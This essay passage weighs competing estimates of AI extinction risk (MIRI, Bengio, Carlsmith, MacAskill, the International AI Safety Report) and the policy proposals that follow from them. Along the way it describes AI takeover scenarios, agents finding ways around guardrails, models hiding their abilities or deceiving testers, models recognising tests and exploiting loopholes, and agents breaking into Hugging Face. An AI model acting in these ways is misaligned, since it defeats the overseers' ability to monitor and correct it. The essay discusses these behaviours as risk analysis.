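Companies want AI that can act, so a system that only gives probabilities may lose out to one that books flights and writes software. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems. This is partly why they propose Scientist AI as a guardrail that companies could add to the agents they are building anyway.

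The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that no such filter can reliably block every harmful prompt, and that a trustworthy system as capable as the untrusted agent would make that agent unnecessary.

A filter that stops nine out of ten harmful accidents can be worth having because it prevents most of the damage. It offers much less protection against an agent that searches for the cases the filter misses, so *AI Safety* recommends adding other, partly independent checks. Even if such an agent is unnecessary in principle, its owner may keep using it because they have already paid for it and a competitor has one too.

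A company that blocks every action whose worst-case risk estimate is 5% will lose business to one that allows any action with an average risk below 2%, and the bolder company will usually seem to have been right. Few companies would choose the stricter rule unless the law also required it of their rivals.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that only global coordination can end the race. They hope Scientist AI would make an agreement easier, because countries could give up the most dangerous agents and still have new medicines and better science. But a government could turn its Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Inspectors would therefore have to check how each country uses its system as well as how the system was built.

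## MIRI's case for near-certainty

MIRI would not expect a guardrail like Bengio's to save anyone. In *The Problem*, MIRI writes that it sees no workable quick fix for a superintelligence with the wrong goals. It thinks survival would probably require a long delay, during which several generations of researchers might have to work on the problem.

Yudkowsky gave the argument at length in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, which MIRI hosts on its website. He published a shorter version in TIME magazine in March 2023. In September 2025, he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) mentions an endorsement of the book from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

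Yudkowsky claims that a safe superintelligence is out of reach with present methods, even by a low standard of safety. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts the problem as solved if there are any survivors. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, because the solutions that work are likely to be simple once somebody has found them.

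### Four steps to extinction

MIRI argues first that training an AI does not reliably give it the goal that the training rewards. Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured passing on genes, but it gave people a taste for sugar and sex rather than a wish for as many descendants as possible. For most of human history, those tastes had much the same results as that wish would have had. Junk food and contraception then let people satisfy the tastes without the nutrition or children that used to follow.

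He expects a similar gap in AI because the world corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals. If an AI wrongly predicts that a bridge will hold a truck, the bridge collapses and training can correct the belief. But if an AI's goal merely coincides with the intended one during training, its score won't reveal the difference, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual spot. *AGI Ruin* summarizes this as "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Developers could try to detect dangerous thoughts and train them away, but that would also favour dangerous thoughts they fail to detect.

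The comparison with evolution has drawn many objections. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that human values form by principles much like those of deep learning. If so, a person growing up is a better comparison for training an AI than evolution is, and parents quite often pass on their values.

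MIRI's Rob Bensinger answers this kind of criticism in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that the case doesn't depend on the analogy to evolution. He says that training for success tends to produce many drives whose combined effect happens to be success. In his view, today's models show many such drives, and developers' repairs seem to hide them without removing them. His example is a model that stays within its rules until the user switches to Portuguese. This is a better argument than the analogy because researchers can check it. But it describes current repairs, and someone could accept it and still expect better ones.

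MIRI next argues that few of the goals an AI might end up with are compatible with human survival. A superintelligence would not have to hate people to harm them. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site. The AI could use the resources that people live on, or remove people because they might build a rival superintelligence. It could also expand its industry so fast that the waste heat made Earth uninhabitable within months.

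Transformer's *Book Review* objects that the authors can't convincingly explain why people keep monkeys around. MIRI would probably answer with the example of horses, which people kept while they were useful and turned into glue once cars replaced them. Neither example settles much. Monkeys survive partly because some people care about them and partly because nobody has yet wanted all of their land. The first reason would apply to people living alongside an AI only if training left it with some concern for them, and the second only if its plans stayed small enough to leave them room.

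MIRI then argues that people would lose the conflict. It asks readers to imagine the AI as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects the AI to win through better technology, as a modern army would against an eleventh-century one. It concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but it expects the AI to plan carefully and run few of them, as the designers of space probes do. It also expects the AI to hide its abilities until it could win.

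This argument is convincing for an AI far more capable than any human, but much less so for the first AI that is slightly more capable than its developers. Lawfare's review of the book treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one try. Engineers learn from their failures, but he argues that a failure with a superintelligence would kill them. He wrote in TIME that if AI developers had to meet even the standards for a road bridge, the whole field would be shut down the next day.

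Tests on weaker systems help only if the same problems appear in them. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considers one problem of superintelligence, that a system may deliberately look well behaved to deceive its programmers. Nobody knows how early this problem appears compared with the others, but if its timing is about average, half of the problems will appear only after it does. Models have since deceived their testers in experiments, so by this reasoning about half of the problems may not have appeared yet. The same reasoning implies that researchers can now study the other half in systems too weak to overpower humans, which is more than they could study when Yudkowsky wrote in 2022.

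### An ice cube in hot water

Yudkowsky and Soares say very little about when or how all this would happen. *Resources for Part II*, their supplement to the book, argues that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, the book gives the example of an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think the one "easy call" people can make is that humans would lose control of superhuman AI.

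The book tells a story about how catastrophe could happen, but the authors say it isn't a prediction. Their fictional AI, Sable, works for 16 hours on mathematics such as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and acquires the means and the desire to escape. If events turned out differently, that would hardly count against the book's thesis. This is convenient for the authors, because a prediction that gives no date or path is very hard to refute before it comes true.

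They are right that such predictions can be sound. A physicist can predict that ice in warm water will melt, without knowing the path each molecule will take, because she has a well-tested theory of heat, according to which nearly all the possible arrangements of the molecules are liquid.

MIRI argues that not knowing what a superintelligence would want does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely. It compares this to a lottery, where a player can only win or lose but does not have a 50% chance of winning, because most tickets lose. This is a correct reply to anyone who assumes that ignorance implies even odds. MIRI also claims to know that bad outcomes likewise outnumber good ones for AI.

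But training doesn't give every possible goal the same chance, as a lottery does with tickets. In *Counting arguments and AI*, segyges illustrates this with the proteins that let the eye see colour. A random string of amino acids would almost never be the protein that detects green, but a few mutations can turn the protein for red into the one for green. Evolution only had to take those few steps, however many useless proteins were possible.

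Suppose one possible goal in a trillion is safe for people. If training made safe goals a thousand times likelier relative to unsafe ones, the chance of getting one would still be only one in a billion. If it made them a trillion times likelier, the chance would be 50%. LawZero's safety case for a predictor without goals also combines a starting share with the factor by which training can change it. Bengio's group assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and that training can't make them common. MIRI similarly assumes that safe goals start out rare and remain too rare after training. Nobody has measured how much training would change either share for a superintelligence, so the claim that doom is an easy call depends on a judgement about training that can't be made by counting possible goals.

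### Whether ignorance is a reason for pessimism

On a 2023 podcast, transcribed in Bankless' *Full Transcript*, Yudkowsky agreed that he must be wrong about something, but he didn't find this comforting. He argued that people building a rocket for the first time will make mistakes, and that mistakes usually make rockets explode. It would be very surprising if one made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. In his view, the less people understand about building a superintelligence, the more mistakes they will make, and the more likely disaster becomes.

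Hinton and Bengio start from the same ignorance, but their estimates range from almost no risk to near-certain disaster. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence until he resigned in 2024, put the risk at 10 to 90%. MIRI fairly cites his range as a sign of how bad things are, but it is also a sign that an expert on the problem did not consider failure nearly certain.

A small calculation supports Yudkowsky by showing how ignorance hurts a project that needs many things to go right at once. If a rocket has 20 parts that must all work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that the rocket flies is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If the engineers understand less and each part has only an 80% chance, the rocket's chance falls to about 1%.

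The result changes if the engineers don't know how hard rockets are to build in general. Suppose rockets are either easy, in which case every part works, or hard, in which case each part has an 80% chance of working. The engineers think the two equally likely. Each part then has a 90% chance of working, as before, but the rocket's chance of flying is the average of 100% and 1%, or about 51%. This uncertainty raises the chance from 12% to 51% because the parts now tend to succeed or fail together.

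Yudkowsky is reasoning about mistakes within a project that he already takes to be hard. Hinton and Bengio are unsure what kind of project it is. Both inferences are valid, and an estimate should allow for both kinds of ignorance. Write $m$ for the probability that MIRI is right about the kind of problem superintelligence poses. If the risk is 99% when MIRI is right and 10% when it is wrong, the total risk is

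$$0.99\,m + 0.10\,(1-m).$$

| Confidence that MIRI is right about the problem | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about what would happen if MIRI were right, yet one can estimate the risk at about 15% and the other at about 95%. The 10% is invented, and a higher figure would bring their estimates closer together. But with these figures, a person has to be about 90% sure of MIRI's whole picture to reach an estimate above 90%, and informed people have disputed that picture for years.

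The rocket comparison also has a weakness that works against MIRI. A builder who overlooks a flaw will be too optimistic, but Yudkowsky is predicting that other people's rocket will fail, so he may instead overlook a solution and be too pessimistic. Someone who examined plans for a spacecraft, for example, might see correctly that the heat of re-entry would destroy it but not think of the ceramic tiles that solve the problem.

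MIRI can reply that a builder needs to solve every fatal problem, while a critic needs to be right about only one. That is true if the problems are separate and the solutions have to work the first time. The argument therefore depends much more on the claim that nobody can retry than on ignorance.

### Must fail, or might fail

Several reviewers of the book agreed that the danger is serious but not that catastrophe is nearly certain. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the first two parts were the best explanation of the risk for general readers. He recommended the book but was not persuaded of its thesis and thought it left crucial counterarguments unanswered.

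Clara Collier's less generous review for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, complains of premises that the authors don't fully explain. She made the objection more precise in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by the MIRI researcher Max Harms. The authors present their reasons as showing that current safety techniques *will* fail, she wrote, when those reasons show at most that the techniques *might*. Harms says at the start of his reply that the reviews by the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Peter Wildeford disputed the book more fairly, though they didn't share his perspective either.

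Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the thesis an extraordinary claim for which the authors offer thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. Some evidence has appeared since. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had argued that the authors never show that a capable AI must come to want things, but its writer later added a finding by Anthropic that might count against this argument. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts. When told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. This fell to 3% when they were told that a positive grade would lead to the punishment.

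The models seem to have pursued a goal that wasn't part of the task, as MIRI predicts. But that goal was apparently to spare someone punishment, so the finding gives little support to the claim that unplanned goals will nearly always be bad for people.

The most useful exchange was with the philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 40%, and on one podcast at 1 to 10%. He thinks MIRI's case leaves out the crucial period between human-level AI and a strong superintelligence. In his view, people would first have to align an AI slightly weaker than themselves, which could then help them align the next one. At every later stage, they would have more help and a better idea of what the next system would be like.

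Bensinger answered that a slower transition is safer only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is safer than driving off a 2,000-foot one. The comparison assumes a single fall, which MacAskill disputes. If AI improves gradually, developers get many tries with systems still too weak to take over, so the fall might come in steps. MIRI's better reply is that such systems never have a real chance to take over, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI that does would behave. Bensinger added that the work people do now is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all of it would be insufficient, even with help from AI and extra time, and he could not find the case for that in the book or in Bensinger's reply.

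Bensinger also points out that forecasts of gradual progress have been poor. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who did more than anyone to popularise them, gave a sudden jump a 30% chance. He later said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about how soon AI would be good at mathematics, and he lost. Bensinger concludes that nobody should bet their family's lives on a trend continuing.

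He is right, but that argument shows that the optimists can't rule out disaster, which is different from the book's conclusion. His comparison with a plane that has a one in ten chance of crashing makes the same point, as does Hinton's bus. A 10% risk is enough for both arguments. MacAskill noticed this and replied that a "10% chance of ruin" was neither what the authors had argued for nor what he had argued against.

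### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, made the best-known attempt to put numbers on the whole argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided it into six claims about the years up to 2070 and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. People will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically (65%).
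2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (40%).
4. Some of these systems will seek power and do enormous damage (65%).
5. They will go on to disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx 5\%.$$

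Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, by multiplying the probabilities of six claims, each conditional on the ones before it. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The first two claims are that building advanced, agentic AI will be feasible and that there will be strong incentives to do it. Setting both to 100%, as somebody might after the progress since 2021, and keeping his original figures for the other four gives about 10%. To reach 90% with six equally likely claims, a person would have to give each of them more than 98%.

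Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 98%. They also forget how much they would learn from the earlier stages coming true, and they leave out other routes to the same result. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles that Donald Trump had to clear to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, and Trump cleared them all. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably more popular than expected, so he has a better than even chance at the fourth.

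The same could be true of AI. If AI systems had already done enormous damage in pursuit of power, people would know that their methods of control didn't work, and 40% for the next claim might then look low. But Carlsmith set each number on the assumption that the earlier claims were true, so multiplying them is correct, and a critic who calls the method a fallacy still has to show which number is too low and why.

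Multiplying probabilities can make catastrophe look likely as well as unlikely. Bensinger lists what he thinks MacAskill needs for a good outcome: researchers can solve alignment with the help of weak AI, they have enough time, the careful companies make no serious mistake, the careless ones don't either, and whoever ends up with superintelligence uses it well. He says he is not multiplying the five, since that would be the multiple-stage fallacy, but he finds it hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together. Multiplying five claims at 80% each would give a 33% chance of safety, whereas Carlsmith's multiplication gave a 5% chance of catastrophe.

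Carlsmith assumes that people survive unless six things happen, while Bensinger assumes that they die unless five things happen. Multiplying the probabilities makes catastrophe look unlikely in the first case and survival look unlikely in the second, but it doesn't establish which outcome is the default. MIRI's reasons for treating death as the default are again that safe goals are rare and that nobody gets a second try. A reader who doubts either claim has no reason to adopt Bensinger's starting point, and MIRI's objection to multiplying probabilities, though a fair warning, doesn't provide one.

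### What MIRI wants governments to do

In 2022 Yudkowsky saw little hope in deciding not to build such systems, because graphics processors, the chips that run AI, were everywhere and an agreement among the leading companies would only give weaker ones time to catch up. *AGI Ruin* allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software, which he has since come to advocate.

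Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), ends by demanding that we "shut it all down". It says that countries with nuclear weapons should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. Yudkowsky thought readers deserved honesty about how much a shutdown would take. In the book, he and Soares propose putting advanced chips under international monitoring and making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most powerful chips unmonitored. They say that if a country refused to shut down a dangerous data centre, other countries would have to be prepared to destroy it.

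MIRI's governance researchers turned this into a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, but people could keep using today's AI applications. The researchers admit that more efficient training methods could weaken the limits and that governments don't yet have the will to sign.

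In 2026, MIRI still wanted a ban, or at least an off-switch, meaning the power to halt AI work. It argues that this power would also help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems spreading a flood of false information during an epidemic, or getting stuck in a loop and slowing down the internet.

### Where 15% and 95% lead to different policies

MacAskill favours what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little. In his reply to Bensinger, he says he worries that MIRI's message will draw people away from these easier measures or make them give up. He had tried to persuade a donor who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, but the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and dismissed it as stupid.

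The probability of catastrophe doesn't by itself determine whether small measures are useful. If a set of measures removed a third of the risk, it would cut 15% to 10% and 95% to about 63%, so it would save far more lives in the second case. MIRI rejects small measures because it thinks they would remove almost none of the risk. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the exchange asked how a collection of small steps could add up to several decades of delay. Someone who puts the risk at 15%, by contrast, usually believes that alignment may be fairly easy, and in that case ordinary safety work could be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

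The probability of extinction matters more for dangerous gambles. Suppose that enforcing a ban would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but might start a nuclear war that killed four billion people. If the risk of extinction is 95%, enforcement saves 760 million lives in expectation, which would justify up to a 19% chance of war. If the risk is 15%, it saves 120 million and would justify only a 3% chance. Many people who find Yudkowsky's passage about nuclear weapons monstrous may just not share his estimate of the risk.

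The level of risk also affects whether rival governments would keep a treaty. Suppose a government values being first to a safe superintelligence at 100, everyone holding back at 70, and extinction at 0. If the risk of extinction is 15%, secretly breaking the treaty to get there first is worth 85 on average, more than the 70 from keeping it. If the risk is 95%, breaking the treaty is worth only 5. Above 30%, keeping the treaty is the better choice. MIRI says that whoever builds a superintelligence will not own it in any useful sense, and a government that believed this would have no reason to race. Governments that put the risk at 15% would need a treaty with much stricter inspection, because each would have a motive to cheat.

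A long ban could be justified whether the probability of catastrophe is 95% or 15%. If delayed cures mean ten million deaths a year, as assumed earlier, a forty-year ban would lead to 400 million deaths, or 5% of the people now alive. To offset those deaths, the ban would have to remove about a nineteenth of the risk if the probability is 95%, and a third if it is 15%. A ban that gave researchers forty years to solve the problem might well remove a third.

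MacAskill wrote that someone could consistently put the risk at 10% and think that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but that he knew nobody who held both views. Hinton comes fairly close. He has publicly put the risk at 10 to 20% and has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, though he has never said that nothing else would help.

The two sides largely agree on what to do first. MacAskill said it would be "extremely valuable" to have the option of slowing AI down, and he denied opposing chip monitoring. Bensinger told Shlegeris that agreement on such things was "overwhelmingly more important" to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50% or much higher. Shlegeris reasonably asked why, in that case, the book had emphasized the one claim that people like him and MacAskill reject.

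MIRI and MacAskill could support the same law on monitoring chips, but they would still disagree about when to use it to halt AI development. MIRI wants to stop now. MacAskill leans towards thinking that somewhat faster progress at present is mildly good, because it would make society take notice earlier and leave less room for a sudden jump later.

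## Documents that people with different probabilities could sign

In May 2023, two years before they argued about the book, MacAskill, Yudkowsky and Soares all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories hold that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio are listed first, followed closely by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

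In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an earlier open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. Bengio signed it, but Hinton didn't because he thought researchers in China would carry on if those in America stopped. Yudkowsky didn't sign either because, as he wrote in TIME, he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

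All of them signed the May sentence, as did people who give very different probabilities. Several of the figures below date from after 2023, and they refer to different events.

| Signatory of the 2023 sentence | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | above 90% if governments don't act |
| Geoffrey Hinton | above 50% privately, 10–20% publicly |
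| Jan Leike | 10–90% |
| Yoshua Bengio | around 20% |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% within a decade |
| Joe Carlsmith | 5%, later above 10% |
| William MacAskill | roughly 1–40% |

They could all sign because the sentence follows from any of these figures. At 1%, the expected loss is 80 million lives, more than Covid-19 killed, so someone with that estimate can still rank extinction with pandemics. Someone who thinks extinction nearly certain will also agree that it deserves priority. LeCun's estimate is too low for the sentence to follow, and he didn't sign. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the day of release, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta, where LeCun then worked.

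The sentence contains no date or measure and doesn't name anyone who should act. An executive could sign it and continue building more powerful AI, perhaps sincerely believing that a careful company should get there first. The list doesn't include reasons for signing, but Yudkowsky probably accepted this text after refusing the March letter because it made no specific request that he could consider too weak.

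The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. If ten researchers each worry privately and expect the others to laugh, all ten keep quiet. Once their names are on a public list, each knows that the others worry and that everyone else on the list knows it too. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before Covid-19 and that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". He didn't specify the guardrails in the one-sentence statement, which would probably have lost signatures if he had.

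### A plan with conditions in it

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, has 25 authors rather than hundreds of signatories, and each had to accept several pages of argument. Bengio and Hinton are the first two authors, and at least 15 of the 25 had signed the one-sentence statement. The list also includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but nobody from MIRI.

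"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and says that unchecked progress could end in human extinction. It gives no probability for either. On timing, it says only that the possibility of AI outperforming humans in many critical areas within this decade or the next must be taken seriously. It also acknowledges that researchers don't agree on how to manage extreme risks.

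Their requests are much more definite. They ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Developers of the most capable systems should have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. Governments should be ready to license such systems and to halt their development if worrying capabilities appear.

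"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" also calls on companies to make if-then commitments, which specify what a developer will do if a model is found to have a particular dangerous ability. Suppose a company promises to stop work if a model can copy itself onto other computers without help, and that stopping would cost $100 billion. An investor who sees a 5% chance of this happening soon would put the promise's expected cost at $5 billion, and might support it because that is relatively little. Another who sees a 95% chance would put the expected cost at $95 billion, but might also support the promise because she thinks it will prevent something terrible.

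That is a sensible basis for a rule, since neither investor has to convince the other first. But their agreement may break down when a model comes close to the line. Keeping the promise will then be expensive, and an investor may start to question whether the test was fair. The plan can usefully postpone a dispute about probability until there is more evidence, but it can't guarantee that people will then keep their word.

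The paper also leaves open how much risk a regulator should accept. This probably matters most to MIRI, whose researchers expect that no safety case for a superintelligence will be sound for decades. They could agree with the whole diagnosis and still consider a third of the budget far too little.

### How a hundred experts wrote one report

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, mandated a series of scientific reports on AI safety. The British government commissioned the work, and staff at its AI Security Institute provide operational support, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

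Governments that commission a report may want to soften it, so the writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content. This stops a minister from changing a finding he dislikes, but it doesn't stop Bengio's own well-known opinions from shaping the text. The best evidence that he hasn't imposed them is that the reports include the views of experts who think he is wrong.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), a lawyers' summary, points out that the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. That makes it easier for people who disagree to take part. A contributor who finds loss of control implausible only has to agree that the text describes her view and other people's views fairly, without endorsing a warning about it. The signatories of the one-sentence statement in 2023, by contrast, all asserted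 the same claim.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Some experts thought severe risks were decades away, while others expected dangers to public safety within a few years.

The January 2025 edition describes three opinions on loss of control: some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. The third opinion is close to hedged framing. MIRI's view fits within the second, although MIRI would find "likely" an understatement. The contributors broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to pose this risk.

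A minister who reads this learns that experts disagree, but not how many hold each opinion. The description would be equally accurate whether 90 of 100 experts thought loss of control implausible or likely. She also can't tell whether a "modest" likelihood means 1% or 15%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, avoids this ambiguity by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

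The Safety Report has good reason not to copy the climate panel here. The panel can often derive a range from models and measurements, but the Safety Report would have to use people's hunches, and the resulting range would look more scientific than it was. A table showing how many contributors hold each view would be less misleading than an average, and would let the minister see whether "implausible" is the view of a few contributors or of half of them. However, governments and the chair chose the contributors, so their views might not be typical of the field.

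### What changed between the editions

The January 2025 edition was partly out of date when it appeared. Writing finished in early December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on tests of some hard reasoning problems. Bengio added a note about these results at the front. By autumn 2025, he and his colleagues had decided that a yearly report was too infrequent and began publishing shorter updates.

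The first update, in October 2025, covered capabilities. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), came out in November and covered how developers and public institutions were managing the risks. Three leading companies had added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies were applying to their own products Bengio's rule for governments, which is to take precautions against a harm that hasn't been shown but can't be ruled out.

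The number of companies with a published safety framework also more than doubled in 2025. This is evidence that companies will promise precautions without agreeing on a probability of disaster. It is weaker evidence that they will keep those promises, since each company writes its own framework and can revise it.

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report still concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but found that they were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, and to find loopholes in the tests. When the edition came out, Bengio told Transformer that "we can't be in total denial about those risks".

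He is right that the danger had become harder to deny. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so researchers' usual way of checking for the danger was becoming less reliable even as they learned more about it.

### The evidence dilemma

Both editions of the Safety Report call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". The January 2025 edition warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting might leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective measures, while waiting could leave society vulnerable. One sentence in a summary is weak evidence, but the omission of "unnecessary" fits a year in which some of the theoretical concerns were observed in practice.

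A calculation using the earlier example shows what the choice depends on. The precaution costs $c = 5$, the catastrophe costs $L = 1{,}000$, and we assume that the precaution works perfectly if it comes in time. We write $p$ for the probability that the danger is real, and $w$ for the probability that, if the danger is real, proof arrives too late.

Acting now costs $c$ whatever happens. Waiting is free if there was never any danger. If there was, it costs $L$ when the proof comes too late and $c$ when it comes in time. Acting now is therefore cheaper on average when

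$$c < p\,\bigl[wL + (1-w)c\bigr].$$

Someone who puts the danger at 10% should act now if there is more than about a 4.5% chance that the proof will come too late. At 50%, a chance of 0.5% is enough. At 1%, the chance has to be about 50%, so someone with that estimate can reasonably wait unless she expects very little warning. People who disagree about $p$ could therefore agree to act early if they agree that warnings are unreliable. How reliable warnings are depends partly on tests, incidents and the speed of progress, and there is more evidence about these than about extinction.

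The word "entrenching" refers to a drawback that this formula leaves out. Suppose the early measure removes only 30% of the risk and also prevents legislators from adopting the perfect measure that later evidence would have suggested. A person who puts the danger at 10% should then act early only if the chance that proof will come too late is above 75%. If legislators can add the better measure once they know about it, that threshold falls to about 17%. Much of the case against early action is therefore a case against laws that are hard to amend, and an expiry date or a compulsory review would answer part of it.

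Some measures also produce the evidence that people are waiting for. If companies have to report dangerous failures, governments learn about them sooner, which lowers $w$. The January 2025 edition describes two other ways of easing the dilemma, without recommending either: an early-warning system that triggers safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and a requirement that developers provide evidence of safety before they release a model. When evidence is missing, the consequences fall on the public under the first and on the company under the second, so choosing between them again raises the question of who bears the burden of proof.

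When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the people who had wanted to wait for evidence got some in time to act on it, which counts in their favour. But a timely warning before one disaster doesn't show that there will be one before the next, especially if later systems are better at hiding what they do.

### A prohibition that needs no forecast

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further than its earlier call for a pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

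According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the letter had a broader group of signatories than any earlier open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. Hardin also lists Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 134,000 signatures, but most came from the general public, so the total is evidence that many people like the idea but not further evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

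A signatory doesn't need to think disaster is likely. A short preamble mentions extinction last and only as a possibility, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security. Someone who thought the risk of extinction was zero could sign out of concern for jobs. Because of the second condition, someone certain that superintelligence would be safe could still sign if they thought the public should decide.

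Even someone who cares only about survival and thinks extinction unlikely could support a prohibition. On the earlier assumption about delayed cures, a ten-year prohibition breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should therefore sign if she believes the ten years would remove almost two thirds of it. Yudkowsky's estimate would also justify signing, though he would expect a much longer prohibition. The text sets no length for the prohibition, so each signatory can assume one that fits her own estimate.

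The first condition also makes expert disagreement a reason for caution, because the prohibition stays in force until there is broad scientific consensus on safety. A sceptic who thinks the danger is invented would have to do more than show that the pessimists lack proof. To end the prohibition, he would have to persuade most of them, or at least most of the people whose views fall between his and theirs.

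Soares, MIRI's president, signed the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), reports that Soares would have written a different text but wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", Sigmund Freud's phrase for the quarrels of people who nearly agree. Yudkowsky, by contrast, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. The new statement calls for a prohibition with no end date, which is close to what MIRI wants, so Soares had less to compromise on.

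MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, specifies which research to stop and which existing applications to leave alone. The statement specifies neither. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus existed, or what would happen to a country that refused to join.

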